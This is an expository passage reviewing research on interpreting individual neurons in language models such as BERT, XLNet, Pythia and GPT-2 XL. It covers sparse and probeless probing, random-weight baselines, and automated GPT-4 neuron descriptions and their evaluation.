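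Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, found the same redundancy without using labels to pick neurons. They grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together, kept one random neuron per group, and trained classifiers on the remaining neurons. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy on average. An average correlation of about 0.3 was enough to group neurons together, so most of the discarded neurons were not duplicates. With a much stricter threshold, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers.

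One would expect this of hidden-state neurons, whose values largely carry over from one layer to the next. The extended study contains an apparent example in RoBERTa, where neuron 750 of layer 1 is active on "-ing" verbs such as "trying" and "considering", and neuron 750 of layer 2 also appears in the list of neurons for such verbs. The total of 9,984 neurons includes both, although they are the same coordinate of the residual stream at two depths.

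Durrani and colleagues also looked at the words that most activate some of the top-ranked neurons. One neuron in RoBERTa responds to superlatives such as "biggest" and "deadliest", and one in XLNet takes negative values on people's names. For other neurons, some of the top words don't fit the label. The top words for the layer 2 "-ing" neuron include "bonuses". An XLNet neuron that they label as detecting third-person verbs responds to "achieves" and "lapses" but also to "installments", so it may respond to the ending "-s" rather than to verbs.

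### Layers and word classes

Since the probe reads all layers at once, Durrani and colleagues could count how many of the selected neurons came from each layer. In most models, neurons for parts of speech and word meaning came mainly from the lower layers, and those for CCG mainly from the final layers. In the extended study, neurons for predicting a word's suffix were concentrated in the first two layers.

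Durrani and colleagues argue that their method gives a sharper picture than training a separate probe on each layer. Earlier work on the transformer version of ELMo found that separate probes did best on parts of speech at layer 1, with layers 2 and 3 almost as good, whereas their method clearly favoured layer 1. But an L1 penalty can lead a probe to drop a source that is only slightly worse than another, so all three layers could still contain nearly equal information.

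Memorisation also complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, and that probes use this to predict the tags. Some of the "part-of-speech neurons" in lower layers may likewise be neurons that help to identify words.

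Whether neurons for syntax are found in higher layers also depends on the syntactic task. In the extended study, neurons for labelling the relation between two words, such as a verb and its object, came mostly from layers 4 and 5 in the models tested, while CCG neurons in XLNet and RoBERTa came mostly from the last layer.

Within each task, some labels needed far fewer neurons than others. Interjections and the word "to" needed few, while plural proper nouns needed many. In the extended study, determiners and numbers needed as few as ten neurons, and nouns and verbs needed many more. Dalvi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in recurrent models. Durrani and colleagues attribute this pattern to the variety of contexts in which nouns and verbs occur. A simpler explanation for at least some of these cases is that a closed class contains few words, so a probe for "to", for example, only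 has to recognise one word.

### What the comparison between BERT and XLNet can support

The 2020 paper reports two differences between BERT and the other models, especially XLNet. BERT's selected neurons come from all layers, while XLNet's come from fewer layers and hardly ever from the embedding layer. BERT's neurons also serve several labels, while XLNet's are more exclusive. Both models needed about 400 neurons for the 44 part-of-speech tags, or about nine per tag if no tags shared a neuron. XLNet used far fewer neurons per tag than BERT, so its tags must share fewer neurons. Durrani and colleagues suggest that less sharing could make XLNet's behaviour easier to predict, because one could isolate the neurons for a given property.

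Comparing the four models doesn't explain why such differences arise. BERT and XLNet predict words in different ways, but also only BERT learned to judge whether two sentences belong together, and only XLNet uses a modified transformer with an extra attention mechanism. The two ELMo models are closer to a controlled comparison of recurrent networks with transformers, but one has three layers and the other seven. The study also used only one trained copy of each model. The accuracies are averages over three runs of the probe, so they don't show how much the results would vary if BERT were retrained.

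In the extended study, RoBERTa's semantic neurons came mainly from the lower layers and its CCG neurons mainly from the last layer, as in XLNet. BERT's were spread evenly, although it shares its architecture and masked-word objective with RoBERTa. These shared features therefore don't explain BERT's pattern on their own, and something in the training recipe probably matters.

The claim that XLNet stores linguistic information in earlier layers has some independent support. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured how much a layer's vectors help compress the labels, a method that accounts for how hard the probe is to train. For relations between words, the best layer was 8 in BERT and 6 in XLNet. XLNet's last layer was much worse than its middle ones, which fits poorly with the idea that syntax is mainly in the top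 layers.

Fayyaz and colleagues also found that the vectors in XLNet's embedding layer are far smaller in magnitude than those in its other layers. They warn that this distorts methods that compare layers by their learned weights. A neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect, but the elastic-net penalties discourage large weights. XLNet's embedding layer could therefore have supplied almost no selected neurons simply because its activations are small.

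The claim that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive has less support. It rests on the weights of one kind of probe, and Dalvi and colleagues found XLNet to be *more* redundant than BERT. Both results could be true if XLNet has many interchangeable neurons for each property but little overlap between properties. But then isolating a unique set of neurons for a property would be harder than Durrani and colleagues suggest.

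Newer models also differ in where such neurons are. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) searched six language models for MLP neurons whose activity follows the rhythm of sentences or phrases. These neurons were concentrated in the early layers of Gemma but in the middle layers of a GPT model. These models, too, differ in many ways.

### Neurons after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and then repeated the neuron ranking. With the top 5% of neurons, part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 94.7% or higher in every case. With the bottom 5%, the models differed dramatically:

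| Fine-tuning task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 94.6% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 94.2% | 60.4% | 35.2% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 94.6% | 84.3% | 10.3% |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that linguistic information becomes less redundant in RoBERTa and XLNet and stays distributed in BERT. In their layer-by-layer probes, BERT's accuracy mostly held up until layer 9. Accuracy in the other two models began to fall around layer 5, and by the upper layers it had dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. The lowest-ranked neurons may therefore be upper-layer neurons that fine-tuning has repurposed for the new task. Consistent with this, the top-ranked neurons shifted towards lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet.

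Fayyaz and colleagues saw the same contrast after fine-tuning on MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. For relations between words, the compression score in the last layer fell from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet, but only from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT. A score of 1 means that the vectors don't help at all.

Durrani and colleagues removed either the top six or the bottom six layers of the fine-tuned models to test whether the models depend on the layers that still contain linguistic information. For RoBERTa on QNLI, removing the top six lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 90.0%, and removing the bottom six lowered it to 63.7%. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.6% and 83.7%, respectively. They take this as a sign that RoBERTa needs the linguistic information in its lower layers, whereas BERT can still get it from higher ones. XLNet fits this explanation less well,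 because it also keeps such information mainly in its lower layers but lost only 7.4 points on QNLI without them, the same as BERT. Removing six layers also removes everything else they compute, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing linguistic information from the effect of losing the rest.

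## Sparse probes, and whether a model uses what a probe finds

Durrani and colleagues ranked hidden-state neurons by the weights of a linear probe, then judged the ranking by how well a second linear probe did with the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking, since a good probe can score well even with badly chosen neurons. They also object that the model may not use the information a probe finds in its neurons. To test both points, they compared three different ways of ranking neurons.

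### Linear, Gaussian and probeless rankings

Antverg and Belinkov slightly modify the linear ranking from Dalvi and colleagues. They rank neurons by the average absolute value of their weights across all labels, instead of giving every label an equal share of the top neurons.

The Gaussian ranking comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They wanted to choose neurons by how well a probe predicts from them, since a probe's weights also depend on its penalties and on correlations between neurons. The obvious way is to add one neuron at a time, always the one that helps most, but with an ordinary probe this is very slow. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons would take around 38,400 training runs for a single grammatical property. Their probe needs to be trained only once:

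1. For each value v of a property, such as "past tense", take the vectors h of all words with that value. Estimate their mean μᵥ and their covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together.
2. Assume that these vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, p(h | v) = N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ).
3. For a new word, compute the probability of each value with Bayes' rule: p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(h | u) p(u).
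4. To get a probe for a few neurons only, keep their entries in μᵥ and Σᵥ and delete the rest.
5. Pick the single neuron that gives the correct values of held-out words the highest probability. Then add the neuron that improves this most, and so on.

Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that a probe needed on average about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT to identify a grammatical feature, and that extra neurons added little. Two neurons could largely separate English past tense from present. The method's weak point is its assumption that neuron activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Some don't, so the estimated information sometimes fell as the researchers added neurons, even though adding a neuron can never remove information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms this problem.

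Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking, called probeless, involves no classifier. They average the vectors of all words with value z to get q(z), and score neuron i by how much its average differs between values:

rᵢ = Σ |q(z)ᵢ − q(z′)ᵢ|, summed over pairs of values z and z′

For a property with two values, this is simply the difference between two averages.

The three methods can give different results even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 on both past-tense and present-tense verbs, but has a standard deviation of 3 on the past tense and 1 on the present. If both tenses are equally common, an activation of 4 has a 99.8% probability of coming from a past-tense verb. The Gaussian probe can use this difference in spread, but the neuron's probeless score is zero, and a linear probe can do little with it.

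### Giving one probe another probe's neurons

Antverg and Belinkov probed multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, for 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, across nine languages. They took hidden-state neurons from layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on up to 150 neurons, chosen from the top of each neuron ranking, from the bottom, or in random order.

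In almost half of the combinations, top-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than bottom-ranked ones, with either probe. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons, and sometimes the reverse was true.

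The Gaussian probe seems to win partly by memorising words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear probe in every combination. It also did especially well on parts of speech, which include many small closed classes. It failed where few informative neurons fit the Gaussian assumption, and in those cases its accuracy could drop below that of always guessing the most common value.

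A fair comparison of the rankings requires using the same probe for each. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but worse when it used more. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that this is because the Gaussian method checks every neuron for its first choice, but then considers only sets that contain its earlier choices. The Probeless ranking usually came third.

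### Changing the model's output

For the second objection, Antverg and Belinkov changed the chosen neurons inside the model and looked at the words it produced. Whichever ranking they used, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. When the output did change, it mostly turned into punctuation or common words such as "and". So a probe can read an attribute from neurons that the model can do without. But this was an easy test for the model, because it only had to reproduce the words in its input, none of which were masked.

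Their other method shifts each chosen neuron towards its average for a different value of the attribute:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ (q(z′)ᵢ − q(z)ᵢ)

The factor αᵢ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the last one chosen. A change counts as a success if the output is a form of the same word with a different value for the target attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "prepared" doesn't. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of the outputs, and 37% of all outputs were successes. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the outputs and produced no successes.

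The table shows success rates for layer 12 of multilingual BERT at the point after which shifting more neurons raised them little. The number of neurons shifted is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
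| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

The order is nearly the reverse of the probing results. The Gaussian ranking gave probes the best small sets of neurons but usually did worst here, while the probeless ranking mostly did best. In XLM-R, the linear and probeless rankings were about equal overall but differed greatly in individual cases. For English tense in layer 7, for example, the linear ranking reached 34% and the probeless ranking only 9%.

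Antverg and Belinkov conclude that probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. But I think the comparison is biased towards probeless, because the size of each shift depends on q(z′) − q(z), the quantity that probeless ranks by. For an attribute with two values, shifting the same number of neurons therefore moves the vector further with probeless than with any other ranking. Probeless also caused more unwanted changes, as one would expect from larger shifts. A fairer test would give every ranking the same total shift.

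The factor of 8 can also push neurons well outside their normal range, which was a problem with some of the extreme settings in Bau and colleagues' translation experiments too.

### How far ranking methods agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for ranking neurons on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three were linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net). The other three were the Gaussian ranking, the probeless ranking and IoU, which measures the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words that have a given property.

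Probe accuracy is a poor way to compare methods for ranking neurons, because random neurons also score well. A classifier that used BERT neurons to distinguish one part of speech from other words reached 81% accuracy with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100. With the top 100 neurons from four of the ranking methods, it reached 95% to 98%.

Fan and colleagues therefore checked whether the methods pick the same neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, the top 10 to 50 neurons overlapped by up to 66% between probeless and the elastic net, and by up to 64% between the elastic net and L1, compared with less than 3% for random selections. However, L2 shared at most 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian ranking overlapped little with any of them. Their headline finding that methods share over 60% of their top neurons holds only for the closest pairs.

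Fan and colleagues propose trusting neurons that several methods select. Probeless and the elastic net work quite differently, so their agreement is some evidence for the neurons they both select. But Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can outvote a different one, and three of their six methods are versions of the same probe. All six measure only how neurons relate to labels, not whether the model uses those neurons.

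### Probes limited to a few MLP neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied probing to MLP neurons, where there is more reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are GPT-style models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting and facts about people.

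The hard part is choosing the k neurons. A layer of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 MLP neurons, and so about 92 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts with a search method that can prove its choice optimal. In each case they retrained a probe on the chosen neurons and measured F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

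F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| How they chose the neurons | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 s |

Ranking neurons by difference in averages, which is essentially the probeless ranking, did as well as the optimal search for choosing one neuron and almost as well for choosing eight. Gurnee and colleagues present the optimal search as an answer to Antverg and Belinkov's first objection, but it is only a partial one, because they ran it on 50 neurons preselected by difference in averages and it often hit its one-minute time limit. Still, a probe with so few weights has much less capacity to memorise.

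### Neurons for French text and for word pairs

Some individual neurons identified the kind of text almost perfectly. One was active on French, another on Go code and another on US patent documents. The Go neuron, in the 1-billion-parameter model, responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

Gurnee and colleagues also set such neurons to zero. This made the model's predictions worse in the matching kind of text and hardly changed them elsewhere, which is evidence that the model uses what these neurons encode. Zeroing one neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

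Other neurons failed this test. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicate a person's gender, their occupation or whether they are alive, but zeroing them one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers about these facts. Either other neurons carry the same information, or these neurons respond to facts the model has already retrieved.

One study searched early layers for neurons that detect 21 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each pair, the probe had to distinguish the full pair from text containing only one of its words. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant".

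Several neurons that each respond to more than one phrase can together identify a single phrase. Suppose neuron A responds to "social security" and "prime factors", B to "social security" and "blood pressure", and C to "social security" and "credit card". If each activation is 1, the sum is 3 for "social security" and 1 for each of the other phrases, so a later layer can pick out "social security" with a threshold of 2. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. They take this as evidence of superposition. Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs never activate the neurons at once.

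They also checked that the neurons were better than arbitrary directions. In early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, the best 50 neurons predicted word pairs better than the best 50 random combinations of neurons.

### Changes with model size

On average, probes needed fewer neurons per feature in larger models, but the pattern depended on the feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and word pairs hardly became easier or harder to read, and some very simple features were easiest to read in the smallest models.

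Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. Larger models learn rarer features and can give some of them their own neurons, but may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would do worse on the larger model, although that model represents capitals in more detail.

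The same problem makes it hard to interpret a feature that needs several neurons. A model might represent "athlete" with a group of polysemantic neurons, or with one neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete, but most responded to words about the sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.

### Why a high score doesn't show that a neuron does only one thing

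An F1 score depends on the examples in the test set, and rare features are usually much more common there than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of the tokens in paper titles and on 1% of all other tokens:

| | Title tokens | Other tokens | Active on titles | Active on others | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 | 3,000 | 950 | 30 | 97% | 0.96 |
| Ordinary text | 5,000 | 995,000 | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% | 0.48 |

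Both rows describe the same neuron. It looks like a nearly perfect title detector in the test set, but in ordinary text two-thirds of its activations are unrelated to paper titles.

Gurnee and colleagues found a real case like this, a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, so the neuron had a fairly coherent role, but a broader one than the label suggested. For the word-pair neurons, the extra activations were unrelated. We can't tell these two situations apart from the score, and even a large sample of text may not include something rare that the neuron also responds to.

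### Probes that succeed on random networks

A probe can also succeed when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This happened because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. The same mistake is easy to make with neurons. If one tests all 524,288 MLP neurons of the largest Pythia model at the usual 5% level, about 26,000 will pass by chance even if none is related to the feature.

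Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve everything, because a network with random weights still passes on information about its input. Different words produce different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with nouns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the trained model with B copies that have random weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

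Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the words themselves, but the probes' accuracy there is no evidence that the model computed it. The sentiment test used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger test might have found a significant difference.

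These experiments probed whole layers, but the problem applies equally to selected neurons. A study of single neurons would need to repeat the selection on every random copy, because the best of thousands of random neurons can also score well. Researchers have begun similar checks on sparse autoencoders. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores learned features with probes that use only the best one or five of them, chosen by difference in averages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions with some of their weights frozen at random values. In one-feature probing, the fully trained ones were significantly better in only 21 of 30 comparisons.

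A claim about what a neuron does needs several comparisons, because each one rules out a different mistake:

| Comparison | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same number of random neurons, with a retrained probe | Almost any neurons would have done |
| The same neurons with a different kind of probe | The score reflects the probe more than the neurons |
| Random labels for words | The probe memorised the words |
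| The same network with random weights | The information was already in the input |
| Random combinations of neurons | Single neurons are no better than arbitrary directions |
| Activations on ordinary text | The neuron also responds to other things |
| Changing the neuron inside the model | The model doesn't use the information |

Most of these comparisons take little compute. Rotating the activations or shuffling the labels requires no retraining of the language model, and 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Antverg and Belinkov made four of the seven comparisons, leaving out random weights, random combinations and ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues covered ordinary text and random combinations for some of their neurons, but not random weights.

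## Text that activates a neuron, and written descriptions of neurons

A probe can only find properties that researchers have thought of and labelled. An older method starts from the neuron instead. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and rank the passages by their highest activation. Then they read the top ten or twenty passages and describe what they have in common.

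The twenty passages out of a million that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample of what it does. They can miss its role at other activation values, as with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B. They also depend on which texts the researchers searched.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched four collections with 624,712 sentences in total: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer vector for a special token at its start, so each of the 768 hidden-state neurons had one activation per sentence. The top sentences for neuron 221 looked like this:

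| Collection | Sentences searched | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or case |

Any one of these patterns would have looked convincing on its own.

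To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so most of the patterns were real. However, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Sets from random directions in the vector space had patterns about as often as sets from neurons, in 27 of 33 cases.

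Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier can tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence comes from. The sentences that lie farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Sentences with similar vectors also tend to have similar content, so the top ten may share a topic because their vectors are close together, even if the topic has nothing to do with the direction. Some annotators were also much more likely than others to see patterns.

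Some neurons do have a consistent relationship with the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% in all four collections, compared with almost none expected by chance. Most of the words were very common, such as "can", "is" and "was", and a person reading ten sentences would hardly notice them.

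Hidden-state neurons are arbitrary axes, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better. But the results for any kind of neuron can depend on which collection of text is searched. Searching a broad sample of the model's own training text reduces this problem, although a sample can still miss rare uses.

### Describe, simulate and score

Reading passages by hand is also slow. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the process at OpenAI for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who later worked on improving the method, summarise the procedure. In outline, it has four steps:

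1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record every neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron, show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number beside each token for how active the neuron was, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only this description and some new excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation.
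4. Score the description by the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose that a neuron responds strongly to "Friday" and less strongly to "morning", and that GPT-4 simulates it from two different descriptions:

| | We | meet | on | Friday | morning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
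| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 | |
| Simulated from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Simulated from "days and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.99 |

For the first description, the averages are 2 and 3, the numerator is 60, and the two sums under the square root are 80 and 62, so the score is 60 / √(80 × 62) ≈ 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the simulation captures, here 73%. The score doesn't depend on scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 for "Friday" would also give 0.85. The description "Fridays" would get the same score, because the text contains no other day.

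The average score for real neurons was 0.151, and only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, had a short description that captured more than half the variance (a correlation above 0.71). OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but that most of those were "not very interesting". *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models.

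A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly or that no short description exists. To help distinguish these, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that are easy to describe. They started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated. These directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 can evidently describe some directions in that layer well, so its limitations don't fully explain the neurons' low scores. But the search optimised the directions for the score, which accounts for some of the gap.

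Correlation also treats an activation that changes the model's predictions the same as one that has no effect. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a second score, which puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is how much the model's predictions change when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(mean) is how much they change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. Both are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. A description scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change the predictions as much as using the average does. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

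### Testing the best descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The researchers tested whether each neuron activates on everything its description covers and on nothing else. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fits the description.

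On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the text that fit its description (precision), and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fit the description (recall). This gave an F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one described as responding to colour words activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

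Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Recall is therefore a strict test of the descriptions, because Bills and colleagues wrote them for strong activations and the neuron's weak ones may follow no pattern. Precision is a more lenient test, since even a very weak response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success.

Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so the score did not help tell better descriptions from worse ones within this group. Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a high score. Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but its score drops only if "2001" appears in one of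 the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%.

Bills and colleagues had noticed that descriptions were overly broad, and such descriptions can benefit in the same way. If a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", a description that mentions only "stop" can still score well, as long as few of the excerpts contain "stop" without "don't".

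Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They made such swaps for groups of neurons whose descriptions mention numbers, verbs, times or places, on tasks such as converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals. These groups cover about 80,000 neurons.

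On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones, though the descriptions for numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the relevant words did far better than either group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the words accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. This result alone is weak evidence against the descriptions, since other neurons may carry the same information, as the ten short-range number units did in the LSTM. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because it shows that there were more effective neurons than the ones chosen by their descriptions. However, the larger groups must have included many neurons with low-scoring descriptions, so this comparison is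 less informative about the best descriptions.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

### Better descriptions and higher scores

Bills and colleagues' prompt for describing a neuron listed every token with its activation, which made the text hard to read. Lee and colleagues instead showed GPT-3.5 the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the two prompts scored about the same (0.121 and 0.124), so the format seems to matter mainly for weaker models.

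Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research lab Transluce, achieved the largest improvement in scores in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. The two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one neuron had its most negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive ones on texts that mention the "eastern Sierra" or the "east coast".

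Their main idea was to write many descriptions and keep the best. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates for each pole, based on top excerpts from chat conversations and web pages. A small simulator, fine-tuned to predict activations from descriptions, then scored every candidate on 20 other top excerpts and 5 random ones. Candidates for the same neuron could score very differently. In one published example, "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB'" and a few similar strings scored 0.86, while "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. The average score rose quickly with the first few candidates and then more and more slowly. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

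On 100 random neurons, Choi and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones written by a human expert, who was one of the authors:

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 |

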